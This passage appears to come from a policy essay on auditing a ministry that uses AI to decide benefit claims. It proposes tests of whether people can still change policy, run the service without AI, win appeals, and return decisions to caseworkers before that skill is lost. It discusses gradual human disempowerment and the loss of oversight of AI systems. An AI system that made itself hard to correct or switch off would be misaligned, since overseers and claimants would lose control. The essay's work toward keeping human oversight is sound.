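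**Can people change the policy?** Parliament could instruct the ministry to treat some group of claimants differently, and the auditor could measure how long decisions take to change. AI should shorten that time. If the time grows because nobody understands how the system applies the rules, the ministry is losing control of its policy.

To test whether people can still run the service without AI, one regional office could work without it for a week each year. If the office handled 60% of its normal cases in 2027 and 20% in 2030, it would have become harder for the ministry to switch the AI off.

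A poor result on the last test isn't always a bad sign. No telephone company could go back to connecting every call by hand, but nobody thinks this has made people lose control of the telephone network, because engineers can still change how it works. Running the service by hand matters most when the ministry can't correct its AI in another way, such as by switching suppliers. Running it by hand also costs money, and claimants might wait longer that week.

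Averages can hide who has influence. If ministers can change the system in a day but claimants can't win a valid appeal in a year, people still control the ministry, but the claimants it is supposed to serve have little influence over it. The auditor should report results separately for ministers, staff and claimants. The auditor should also compare claimants who have jobs with those who don't, because if the argument about disempowerment is right, appeals should stop working first for the people whose work nobody needs.

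Before the ministry hands decisions over to AI, it should decide which results would make it return them to caseworkers. By 2030, the caseworkers who could make those decisions may have retired.
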